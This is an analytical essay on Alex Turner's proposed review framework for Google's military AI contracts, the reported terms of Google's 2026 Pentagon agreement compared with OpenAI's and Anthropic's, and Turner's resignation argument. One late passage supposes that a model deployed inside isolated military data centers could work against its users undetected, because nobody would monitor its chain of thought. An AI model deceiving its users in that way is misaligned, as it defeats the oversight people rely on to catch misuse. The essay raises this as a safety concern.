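7. If at least five of the seven members maintain it, they send the file to a committee of the company's board within ten business days. A finding under Standard 2 needs six votes. The committee can ask for a briefing but does not have to act.
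8. The next yearly report to AI staff includes the override in its count, along with the level of the executive responsible and whether the panel still disagreed.

Turner writes in his essay that he "capped delays at 10 days", but his proposal allows twenty business days. Even that is not a firm limit, because the period starts only once the documentation is complete, and the Review Body defines what counts as complete.

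The proposal is also inconsistent about when the explanation is due. Turner writes in the passage on new contracts that the deal must wait until an executive either starts corrective action or explains in writing. In the passage on findings, he gives the executive 30 days and doesn't repeat that the contract must wait. The two passages are consistent if the 30 days apply only to contracts already running, but Turner doesn't say so. Google's lawyers could have argued that the chief executive was allowed to sign first and explain a month later.

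The voting rule has a more serious flaw. If both public-sector members had to withdraw because their division had negotiated the contract, only five members would be left. They could still send a Standard 1 finding to the board if they all agreed, but a Standard 2 finding needs six votes, so the board might be unable to act on a profiling contract negotiated by Google's sales division.

### What would bind the customer and what would bind Google

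The standards would bind customers through contract clauses and, for ordinary cloud accounts, through enforceable terms of service. If the Review Body confirmed a violation, Google could end the contract but would not have to.

The proposal would have left Google's leaders much freer. The chief executive could have approved a contract that the panel had found to violate Standard 1, and would have owed the panel only an explanation. Turner's standards would have bound the Pentagon only in contracts where Google's executives chose to apply them.

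Turner deliberately made the panel advisory, but he describes one exception. Nobody could remove or weaken the monitoring and suspension systems without the Review Body's approval, because every other check depends on them. His proposal gives the members at least one more veto. If Congress passed binding rules on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance, Google could retire the corresponding standard only if the Chief Scientist and five of the seven members agreed that the law was at least as strict. Executives could still remove either veto by rewriting the panel's mandate on 30 days' notice.

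### Dependence on the Chief Scientist

Turner calls the Chief Scientist the "single root of trust" in his design and admits that he was betting everything on Dean anyway. He argues that the Chief Scientist has to be reasonable only long enough to appoint the Review Body. After that, its members' independence and the staff's knowledge of its findings would keep it honest.

The Chief Scientist would keep considerable power over the review panel. He or she would appoint its members and could remove any of them mid-term with a written explanation, which only the other members would receive. The Chief Scientist would also be the first executive to see each adverse finding and could overrule it without involving the chief executive.

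Turner planned for the possibility that the Chief Scientist would leave Google. Those powers would then pass to the panel's chair, not the next Chief Scientist, so Google could not neutralize the panel by appointing someone more compliant. Dean left in August 2026, so the rule would have applied within months. The chair would then have appointed the panel's new members and ruled on its findings while also leading it. Management might well have seen that as a reason to give the 30 days' notice.

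Dean had not taken up the idea of heading the panel, which was the more immediate problem, and Turner thought success was much less likely without him. Hassabis, the executive Turner approached next, had said that a governance board probably would not do the right thing in a crisis.

### Whether disclosure would deter executives

Staff would learn from the yearly report how many findings leadership had overruled, but not which contracts were involved or how the executives had defended their decisions in writing. For example, the report might show that the chief executive had overruled the panel twice and that the panel still disagreed both times. The contracts could have been running for most of a year by the time staff learned this.

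Turner's view of Google gives some reason to doubt that this would worry anyone in charge. He had already given up on petitions as a way to influence management, and a report that upset the same people would have no obvious advantage over a petition.

It would have some advantages, though. The numbers would come from a panel that management had appointed, so executives could not easily dismiss them as activism. They would also reach the few researchers Google most needed to keep. And a report sent to so many employees would probably leak, since The New York Times had learned of Turner's supposedly private petition to Dean within days.

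A less prominent rule might have had more effect. Any covered employee assigned to a government deployment could ask whether it complied with the standards, and the panel would have to answer within ten business days. If executives had overruled a finding, the panel would identify the standard and say whether the Chief Scientist or the chief executive had made the decision. Google could not then require that employee to keep working on the project or penalize a request to move. Before overruling the panel, an executive would therefore have to consider whether enough skilled people would stay on the project. The rule would not have helped most researchers who improve Gemini in general, because they are not assigned to a particular deployment.

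### The liability argument

Turner also wanted to give Google's lawyers a reason to support the plan, so he argued that it would protect the company in court. His main example was *Al Shimari v. CACI*, in which three Iraqis sued a contractor that provided interrogation services at Abu Ghraib prison. In 2024 a jury awarded them $42 million for CACI's part in their torture, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in March 2026, around the time Turner was writing. He concluded that a contractor could be liable for work done under government direction even when nobody could sue the government. He wrote that a documented review process would give Google a defense against negligence claims.

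The award no longer stands. The Iraqis had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in American federal courts. On June 23 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco v. Doe* that judges may not create new kinds of claims under that statute. The Iraqis then argued in the appeals court that their claims resembled piracy, one of three old offenses that the *Cisco* ruling left alone, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). In the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), issued on August 28, the judges rejected that argument, withdrew their March opinion and ordered the case dismissed. The plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, as the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict*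 (2026) announced on November 30.

Turner could not have known this in March, but when he published the Framework in July, about three weeks after the *Cisco* ruling, it still presented the $42 million award as good law. *Cisco* was also much closer to Google's situation than the Abu Ghraib case was. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), Falun Gong members claimed that surveillance technology from Cisco Systems had helped the Chinese government persecute them. They lost because they could not bring such claims at all, so Cisco did not need to show that it had been careful.

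*Al Shimari* was an awkward example even before the reversal. A company can use a file showing reasonable care to defend itself against a negligence claim, but the jury found that CACI had conspired to commit torture, which is deliberate wrongdoing.

Another case better supports Turner's argument. Winston Hencely, a former soldier, sued the contractor Fluor under South Carolina law over a suicide bombing by one of its workers at an American base in Afghanistan. On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court allowed such suits where the contractor had departed from the military's instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that federal law still blocks a claim when the contractor's conduct can be considered the government's own.

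If the military chose a target with Gemini and Gemini worked as the contract required, Google could argue that the decision was the government's. Google would be more exposed to liability if a model malfunctioned in breach of the contract and people died as a result. Records of careful testing would help in that case, but the Review Body would mainly examine how customers planned to use the AI, and much less whether it worked. The monitoring Turner proposed might increase the risk, because a company that can see misuse and has 72 hours to stop it is easier to accuse of negligence than one that can't see it.

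### The privilege argument

Turner's second promise to the lawyers was secrecy. A representative of Google's general counsel would attend every deliberation but not vote. Turner claims that this would make the panel's discussions and findings privileged, so a plaintiff could not force Google to hand them over. Google could still show parts of the record to a court when that helped its defense.

American courts protect confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, but a company cannot extend that protection to ordinary business decisions just by inviting a lawyer to the meeting. Some of the panel's work would qualify, such as a question to counsel about the law of war. But when Turner sent the plan to Hassabis in April, he described its purpose as "independent technical and ethical assessment", and a plaintiff could quote that to argue that the panel was not seeking legal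 advice. The underlying facts, such as how many targets each reviewer handled, would not be privileged in any case.

Selective disclosure is also risky. A company that uses part of a privileged record to defend itself may have to disclose the rest on the same subject, because courts try to prevent one side from showing only the pages that help it. For Google, the rest could include a finding that a contract violated the company's own rules and a memo from the chief executive explaining why Google went ahead anyway. Those documents would be very strong evidence for a plaintiff, so a cautious lawyer might have advised Pichai not to create the record.

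### The objection that the Pentagon would have refused

Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected the Framework and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would have supplied its models anyway. Altman similarly told OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

Turner asked for so much that a refusal is very likely. The Pentagon had tried to punish Anthropic for insisting on two exceptions. Turner wanted stricter versions of both, along with continuous monitoring and a switch. Where a contract allowed "all lawful use", he also wanted Google's general counsel and cleared reviewers to read the government's legal memoranda, and a neutral third party to verify compliance.

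The plan would also have applied to Google's existing contracts. The company would have had 180 days to assess them all and would then have tried to renegotiate or leave the ones that failed. These reportedly included unclassified Pentagon work on "all lawful" terms.

Turner expected to bargain and included provisions he was willing to give up. The only example he gives is the referral to the board. Dropping it would have pleased Google's executives but made no difference to the Pentagon. A shorter proposal based on cloud-only deployment and monitoring by cleared staff might have had a better chance, since OpenAI says it obtained both.

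In reply to the objection, Turner says Google could have walked away. He thinks a second refusal, from a company of Google's size, would have encouraged the rest of the industry to be more independent. He adds that Google might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown signs of independence earlier. By mid-March, when he had a draft, OpenAI had already signed.

The Pentagon was also making itself harder to pressure. Its under secretary Emil Michael later said it would "never again" rely on a single AI provider, and he listed eight companies with new agreements. With that many suppliers, the Pentagon could have replaced Google, so a refusal would probably have kept only Google's AI out of autonomous weapons. Dean and Hassabis had promised no more than that for their own part in 2018.

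## April 2026: the proposal stalls and Google signs

Dean had not taken up the Framework, so Turner spent a week trying to get it to Google's leaders through his managers. He only ever learned of one senior person who was working hard to stop the Pentagon deal. On April 1 he gave up on the usual channels and sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis.

### Hassabis and the policy staff

Turner thought Hassabis would not resign over a contract but might win some of the transparency rules if he pushed for them. In a message of only a few lines, which he reproduces in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner described the oversight as advisory and said Hassabis could consider the two standards separately. That made it easier to accept part of the plan, but the easiest part to accept was a panel that executives could overrule. In the published text, Turner does not mention Google's talks with the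 Pentagon or set a deadline for a reply.

By Turner's account, Hassabis told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate the Framework. Turner sent it to both and heard nothing. He reminded them a few days later, and one referred him to junior colleagues. About a week later, he spoke to those colleagues, who seemed excited but said he would not hear back for months.

Turner returned to the senior pair, and one asked him to come back with updates. A few days later he told them time might be short, citing the Pentagon's July 8 deadline. He said he would accept a decision that Hassabis need not look at the Framework again, as long as they made one. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer their questions. They did not reply, and Google signed less than four weeks after his message to Hassabis.

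Turner says he still doesn't know what happened and that there may have been "some unknown but legitimate complication". Perhaps the policy staff knew that Google was already writing its own terms. Woo, a reporter at The Information, wrote during the talks that Google had proposed extra contract language to restrict how the Pentagon used its AI. If the staff knew about that language, they may not have been free to discuss it with a research scientist. Three weeks was also a short time to assess a 25-page proposal that would have changed how Google approved government AI contracts. In either case, the staff could still have sent Turner a one-line reply turning him down.

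Turner adds that "the company's CEO wanted it evaluated, after all", which makes the silence look like disobedience. But Hassabis ran DeepMind, not Google, and he may have told Turner to take the document to two colleagues just to end the conversation politely. Turner does not say that Hassabis asked the two for an assessment or followed up. Turner is the only source for these exchanges.

### The letter to Pichai

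On the weekend of April 25, Turner heard rumors about the deal. He offered to work through the weekend on anything Dean thought wise, but nothing came of it. He also signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified AI work.

The letter became public on Monday, April 27. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quoted the signers' warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported more than 580 signers, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. Other reports put the total above 600.

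The signers mainly argued that Google could not see what the military did with its AI on an air-gapped network, so it would have to take the Pentagon's word. They concluded that Google would have to "reject any classified workloads" to be sure it played no part in serious harm, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

Turner thought this was the wrong limit, though better than none. He does not explain why, but the Framework would have allowed sales that the letter ruled out: narrow translation and maintenance tools for air-gapped networks, and more capable models for classified networks that Google could monitor. The letter also did not address unclassified work, so it would not have stopped an immigration agency from using Gemini to profile protesters.

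The letter's demand was simpler to follow than the Framework, because a company can easily tell whether it has signed a classified contract. Google could have complied without definitions, monitoring or a review panel. But the signers were asking Google to leave a whole market, and they asked very late. Bloomberg reported on the letter around noon in Washington, and Google signed the deal that same day.

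### What Google signed

A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement to Bloomberg, and a person familiar with the deal said it was signed at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27 (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The Information first reported the terms, citing one person familiar with them. Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat. He says Google never announced the deal internally. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous DeepMind researcher who made the same complaint a week later.

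Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) and The Decoder relayed four main terms:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". A separate source confirmed to Axios that the agreement covered "all lawful use".
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- The parties agree that the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, which here include target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control".
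- Google gets no right to control or veto the government's "operational decision-making", as long as it is lawful.

Google told Bloomberg that it had amended an existing Pentagon contract. A spokesperson for its public-sector business called the deal an extension of a November agreement, according to The Decoder.

### Why "should not" does not bind the Pentagon

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, says the words "is not intended for, and should not be used for" have no legal weight. They describe certain uses as undesirable, but the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead with them. If the Pentagon used Gemini to compile a file on every resident of a city, for example, Google could point out that the parties had agreed this was undesirable, but it could not claim a breach and seek a remedy, as it could if the contract said "shall not".

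Even if the sentence were binding, the phrase "appropriate human oversight" would make it weak. Amos Toh of New York University's Brennan Center notes that the phrase does not necessarily require human involvement between identifying a target and ordering fire. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons does not necessarily require it either.

Another ambiguity is whether the human oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the parties do not object even in principle to mass surveillance of Americans, as long as somebody supervises it. A Google spokesperson repeated the ambiguity, telling reporters that the company opposed AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight".

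The other terms leave Google no way to enforce the sentence. Google has no contractual right to veto a lawful operation, and the Pentagon's lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful. Google also can't rely on Gemini to refuse, because if the model declined to rank people as targets, the Pentagon could ask Google to change that. Bullock told Nolan that the agreement obliges Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Google may therefore have to help the Pentagon do what the agreement says it should not.

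Turner had expected Google to sign. He writes that he was surprised only that the deal "paid the barest of lip service to ethical concerns".

These conclusions rest on a few sentences of a contract that nobody has published in full. Engadget reported in *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* that the complete details are classified. The public does not know whether or how the contract defines autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. It is also unclear whether Google can refuse a request to adjust its filters, whether its staff can see how the military uses Gemini, or whether limits in the November agreement still apply.

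The most important unknown is whether Google can end the agreement over misuse. That right would give Google some leverage, though Tillipman points out that a supplier can terminate only after the use it objects to has happened. In the statements reporters quoted, Google defended the deal and didn't dispute any of the reported terms.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI had announced its own agreement two months earlier, hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and published some of the wording. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It also claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

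The contract language is weaker than those red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Neither federal statute nor the Pentagon's directive required a person to approve each attack, so the ban would rarely apply. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer who had done some informal consulting on the dispute, concludes that the weapons paragraph "effectively achieves nothing".

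In response to the worry that the government might change its rules, OpenAI said the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so its models would have to meet the current standards even if the Pentagon relaxed them. In the published text, however, only a sentence on testing cites a dated version of the directive (January 25, 2023). The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive, so unless an unpublished clause settles the question, the Pentagon could argue that the new policy governs when OpenAI's models need a human in control.

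The February text on surveillance was also weak. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only as existing law defined it, which left agencies free to buy records from data brokers. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment on March 2. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the change but had not formally signed it.

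The amendment says the AI "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and that the Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI added that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement, but OpenAI's page quotes no contract language for this. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" during the week only raised more questions about what it was willing to do for the government.

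The former CIA lawyer found another gap in the words "U.S. persons and nationals". They cover citizens and permanent residents but leave out undocumented immigrants and foreigners staying legally but temporarily. The lawyer suspects the government wanted to use AI to monitor undocumented immigrants. Turner's Standard 2 avoids this gap by giving its strongest protection to everyone on American soil.

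Even so, the amendment was a real concession. It used the binding word "shall" and dealt with purchased data, the gap in the law that Amodei had cited when he refused the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon agreed to it after it already had a deal.

### Whether Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's

Turner writes that Google's restrictions were "even weaker than OpenAI's". The table compares both agreements with Anthropic's red lines and the Framework.

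| | Permitted use | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Who interprets the limits | Supplier's technical control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red lines | Military work outside two exceptions | No mass surveillance of Americans | None that are fully autonomous, while AI remains unreliable | Anthropic, reportedly | None after deployment, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI, February | All lawful purposes | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans, as existing law understands it | AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Mainly the government | Cloud only; OpenAI runs its own filters |
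| OpenAI, amended in March | Same | Adds a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including with purchased data | Same | Same | Same |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" | "Should not", without appropriate human oversight | The government | Google must help adjust filters on request |
| The Framework | Work that meets both standards | No AI judgments from bulk data about people not already singled out | An accountable person must judge each attack | Google's Review Body, unless executives overrule it | Monitoring and suspension; only narrow models on air-gapped networks |

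Turner's claim is best supported on surveillance. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and that Google's had no such guarantee. OpenAI's wording has loopholes, but a deliberate program to track American citizens with purchased location data would appear to breach it, while the reported terms of Google's agreement would allow such a program.

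OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, while Google promised to adjust its own on request. OpenAI's discretion is an advantage only if its filters would prevail over the "all lawful purposes" clause, which is unsettled. There is no public example of OpenAI blocking a military request.

The claim is much weaker for weapons. OpenAI accepted a binding ban that applies to almost nothing, and the broader statement Google accepted isn't binding. Neither would stop the Pentagon from using the model in a weapon that selects its own targets. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only deployment prevents this, because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. That may be true of a small drone that loses its radio link, but a model in a data center could still choose targets for weapons that stay connected.

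The evidence is also uneven, because Google's terms leaked, while OpenAI chose which passages to publish and had an incentive to pick the most reassuring ones. Bullock warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said that Google's agreement was "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. On that evidence, Turner is right about surveillance and filters, but the two agreements offer about equally little protection against autonomous weapons.

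Google might have been able to get better terms. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the terms it had received. If the Pentagon agreed, Google could have had the same ban on intentional domestic surveillance just by asking for it. Woo's report suggests that Google did ask for some restrictions, and the "should not" sentence may be what remained of them. Nobody outside the talks knows whether Google's negotiators asked for binding language and were refused, or proposed weak language from the start.

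### Google's defense and the meaning of "API access"

Google defended the agreement as ordinary business. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quoted a spokesperson's statement that the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security. According to Nolan, Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so.

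Google's spokesperson told Reuters that the company was selling "API access to our commercial models" on "industry-standard" terms, with some of it running on "Google infrastructure", and called this a responsible approach. Google also said that providing this access did not involve building custom models for the Pentagon.

An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The supplier normally runs the model on its own computers, so it can scan the requests and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Turner says managers often cited "API access" to reassure staff, a phrase he calls technically true but misleading. He doubts that a commander would send details of a secret mission to Google in a form the company could read, so he guesses that the requests go to servers inside an isolated military cluster.

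Google's statement is compatible with that guess, because "Google infrastructure" could mean the company's data centers or Google servers inside a military facility. Turner's reasoning is sound within its limits, but OpenAI's account of its own deployment suggests that a classified network does not necessarily exclude the supplier. No public report describes a similar arrangement for Google.

Turner asks whether API access provides any protection. It could provide some, even on an isolated network. If the military can only send requests and cannot copy the model's weights, it cannot retrain the model without Google's help. Under the reported terms, however, Google has already promised to help adjust the filters when the Pentagon wants them changed.

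Although better visibility would not have given Google a veto either, it would have let Google's leaders see what their AI was doing. Hassabis and Dean, who had pledged not to support autonomous weapons, could then have known whether they were keeping their promise.

Turner also sees a danger in isolating models inside military data centers, even if the military's intentions are good. AI developers look for signs of deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. He expects that by default nobody with the right training would do this there, so a model working against its users would be harder to catch. He hopes the military will develop that expertise itself.

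### The drone swarm contest

The day after the signing, Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google had quit a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms. Google withdrew on February 11, a few weeks after submitting its proposal, even though the proposal was among the successful ones. According to records Bloomberg reviewed, the decision followed an internal ethics review.

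The contest was about weapons. Commanders would direct a swarm by voice, and later stages called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", according to *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, UAS Vision's reprint of Bloomberg's story. The Pentagon picked OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, among others, to compete. Google's withdrawal disappointed some of the employees who had worked on its entry.

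Google gave the Pentagon a different reason, a lack of "resourcing". It told Bloomberg that it wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective, and it did not answer questions about an ethics review. The records show that the review came before the withdrawal, but not that it was the cause. Still, the timing counts in Google's favor, because the company withdrew two weeks before the ultimatum to Anthropic became news and before Turner began campaigning on military AI. His campaign therefore cannot explain the decision.

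Turner accepts that Google apparently has an ethics review "with teeth that bite, at least sometimes", but argues that it works only when reviewers can tell from a contract what it is for. They can see that a drone swarm contest involves weapons. They cannot see the uses in an agreement for any lawful purpose, and Turner says the Pentagon will not tell Google afterward that it used Gemini in a bombing. He adds that Google's current principles require benefits to substantially outweigh harms, which the company cannot judge without knowing the uses.

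This is a strong answer, and it also applies to Google's distinction between general-purpose access and custom weapons work. The Next Web wrote that the distinction "may be meaningless" on classified networks. Google refused to help build one system for directing drones but agreed to supply a model that the Pentagon may use to build or run another. The anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but worried about the precedent for later models.

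The contest also shows a weakness in Turner's proposal. Because the Framework exempts research and development that does not involve live use against real targets, Google could probably have stayed in the contest without violating Standard 1. Anthropic's red lines were no stricter here. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that the company entered the same contest during its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic judged that its entry was consistent with its limits, but the Pentagon did not select it. If the ethics review caused Google's withdrawal, Google followed a stricter rule on weapons development in February than either Anthropic or Turner had written down.

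### Agreements with eight companies

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The first press release named seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs. Oracle joined the list later that day, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported, but Anthropic did not.

In its announcement, the War Department said the companies would deploy their AI for "lawful operational use" in warfighting, intelligence and administration. It did not publish the contracts or mention any limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance, so the public cannot tell whether any of the eight companies got better terms than Google.

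The announcement gave some support to Google's claim that its terms were standard for the industry. Turner replies that they had become standard "thanks in part to Google". OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful use" terms for classified work before Google, so Google did not set the precedent. But in late April they were the only rivals known to have accepted such terms, and a refusal from Google would have left the largest AI developers divided.

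## Why Turner concluded he could not stay

After Google signed the deal, Turner remained at DeepMind for six weeks, but he writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he "just couldn't do any more work." The next time he went to the office, it reminded him of going back to an old high school where he no longer belonged.

He had avoided reporters during the campaign, but now he criticized the deal openly on X. "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this," he wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted a week after the signing. On June 9, his last day, he pointed out in DeepMind's discussion channel that Hassabis had removed the weapons ban from Google's principles and had then said that nothing had changed. Many colleagues replied that they were disappointed.

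The deal prompted his resignation, but he had other reasons to consider leaving. In February he realized that Google would probably sign, and he began to wonder whether he could do better AI safety work elsewhere. He thinks he would have stayed only "a few more months" without the deal. A comment under his essay, apparently by Turner himself, mentions a forecast he made on January 1 about whether he would leave DeepMind in 2026. He was already considering the possibility before he began campaigning, though the forecast doesn't show that he expected to leave.

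Turner left without a new job and was still unemployed when he published his account in July. He says that researchers who quit a leading AI laboratory often join another and collect a large bonus, but that he did not contact competitors and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Giving up a salary with nothing to replace it is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show that he was right.

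Turner could not have expected his departure to hurt Google much, since he thought the company could easily replace most of its researchers. But leaving made it easier to publish a detailed criticism of his former superiors, which he did five weeks later.

### The argument from the pledge

Turner presents his own exit mainly as a matter of conscience. He makes a more formal argument about the senior colleagues who signed the 2018 pledge and stayed:

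1. Signers promised neither to participate in nor to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.
2. The Pentagon wants to use AI in such weapons.
3. Google agreed to supply its AI to the Pentagon and gave up the power to restrict how the Pentagon uses it.
4. Anyone who knows this and keeps building the AI is supporting those weapons.
5. A signer at Google should therefore publicly explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say plainly that they no longer hold it and why, or quit.

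The pledge's wording is public and clear, but the claim about what the Pentagon wants is harder to establish. Turner notes that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request included more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps. But a budget category can include weapons that the pledge allows, such as missile defenses, and the Pentagon's spokesman had denied any interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. A safer claim is that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of using such weapons. Its directive permits weapons that choose their targets after activation, and it punished Anthropic for refusing to supply AI for fully autonomous ones.

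Turner is also right about Google's loss of control, as far as anyone can tell from the reported terms.

### Permitting a use and supporting it

The argument depends most on the step from building a model to supporting a weapon. People do not usually say a company supports everything its customers do with a general-purpose product. Selling trucks to an army helps it in a general way, but few would say the manufacturer supports a massacre because soldiers drove to it. A signer could argue that Gemini, like a truck, is closer to a general-purpose product than to a weapon.

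Turner imagines a signer arguing that a deal can fail to prohibit autonomous weapons without actively supporting them, and he answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Google chose terms under which it might never learn what the Pentagon did with Gemini, so its employees cannot excuse themselves by saying they did not know.

That answers a plea of ignorance well, but it does not prove that anyone has supported a weapon. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used Gemini in an autonomous weapon, and if it never does, Google's engineers will not have helped to build one. They have, however, accepted the risk of helping. Suppose a pharmacist promises never to assist a poisoner, then sells arsenic to a customer who insists on no restrictions on its use. The pharmacist has been reckless with the promise even if the customer uses the arsenic only to kill rats. How reckless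 the pharmacist was depends on how likely a poisoning was and how much the pharmacist knew.

By that standard, Google's position is worse than the truck manufacturer's. An army that buys trucks does not usually demand that the manufacturer drop its objection to a particular use. The Pentagon had just fought publicly over limits on autonomous weapons, so Google knew which freedom the Pentagon was insisting on. Google also reportedly promised to help adjust its filters on request. If Gemini refused to select human targets and Google's engineers removed that refusal, the engineers would be participating in the ordinary sense of the word.

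Google had shown some reluctance to build weapons. It had withdrawn from the drone swarm contest, and after signing the deal it repeated to Axios that nobody should use AI for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". But neither the withdrawal nor the statement limits what the Pentagon may do with Gemini.

Responsibility also varies with a person's role. The Future of Life Institute lists dozens of Google engineers and DeepMind researchers as signers, along with the executives. An engineer who maintains a mapping product contributes much less to a Pentagon system than Dean did as co-lead of Gemini. Turner's argument covers only people who continue to build the AI itself, and it applies most directly to DeepMind, which signed as an organization and makes the model.

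The demand for an explanation is therefore better justified than the demand to quit. Reasonable people can disagree about whether improving a general-purpose model counts as "support", but a leader who made a public promise before their company signed this deal owes the public an explanation of how the deal is consistent with that promise.

In his shorter article, Turner argues that signers must keep their promise even when doing so hurts them. If so, a signer cannot escape the obligation by announcing that they no longer hold the pledge, which Turner lists as an honest option. He can consistently call the announcement honest, but he cannot consistently call it a way of keeping the promise.

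Turner also leaves out people who stay and openly oppose the deal. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" and said the decision made him "incredibly ashamed" to be associated with the lab (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). A signer who did the same would not be silent, but would still not have explained how staying was consistent with the pledge.

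### Turner's own position

Whether Turner signed the pledge is unconfirmed. He does not say so in either of his accounts, and he is not among the prominent individuals named at the top of the list of more than 5,000 signatories. DeepMind and the Berkeley center where he had worked both signed as organizations, but those signatures were not personal promises by everyone who worked there.

If he did not sign, staying would not have broken a promise. But his claim that building the model supports the weapons applies whether or not anyone signed. Anyone, including a safety researcher, who accepts that claim and thinks such weapons are wrong has a reason to leave. Alignment work makes a model more likely to do what its developers intend, which could make it more useful to an army. Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons was that AI was not yet reliable enough.

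The timing is more awkward for Turner. In February he told colleagues about press reports that Google had already accepted "all lawful" terms for the Pentagon's unclassified work, and he stayed for more than three months after that. If building a model becomes supporting weapons once the company gives up the power to restrict its uses, his argument already applied in February, at least for anyone who believed the reports.

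Turner had a good reason to stay at first, because he was trying to stop a broader deal and could do more from inside. But people who defend staying at Google make the same argument. He left after he had tried and failed, which suggests a rule that staying is acceptable while there is a real chance of changing the outcome. That rule is more reasonable than the one in his formal argument, though each person has to judge when the chance has gone.

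### The case for a seat at the table

Hassabis made a fuller case for staying inside Google in conversations with his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, whose book *The Infinity Machine* Turner quotes. He was talking about DeepMind's failed attempt to win more independence from Google, not the Pentagon deal.

In those negotiations, Hassabis had wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that nobody would have to rely on Google's good faith. He came to think this was unrealistic. He doubted that a governance board would act well in a crisis, and he thought that people writing a safety charter years in advance would probably set the wrong limits. He decided to focus on earning trust instead. He argued that someone who is involved when a safety issue comes up can help decide it, and can build a record of shared successes with the people who run the company. He described the change as growing up, from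 idealist to realist, "but hopefully still with your values".

Google's history partly supports his doubts about fixed rules. The condition he described for the 2014 sale ruled out all military and intelligence uses, presumably including the defense of a country's computer networks. By 2025 he thought Google had a moral duty to help with cyber defense. If he was right, DeepMind's condition had ruled out work that Google ought to do.

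Hassabis's objection to writing rules in advance gives no reason to leave the 2018 pledge's line against lethal autonomous weapons out of a contract. In February 2025, almost seven years after the pledge, he told Axios that he still did not think "we should have lethal autonomous weapons", though some countries were building them. By his own account, then, the signers had drawn the line in the right place.

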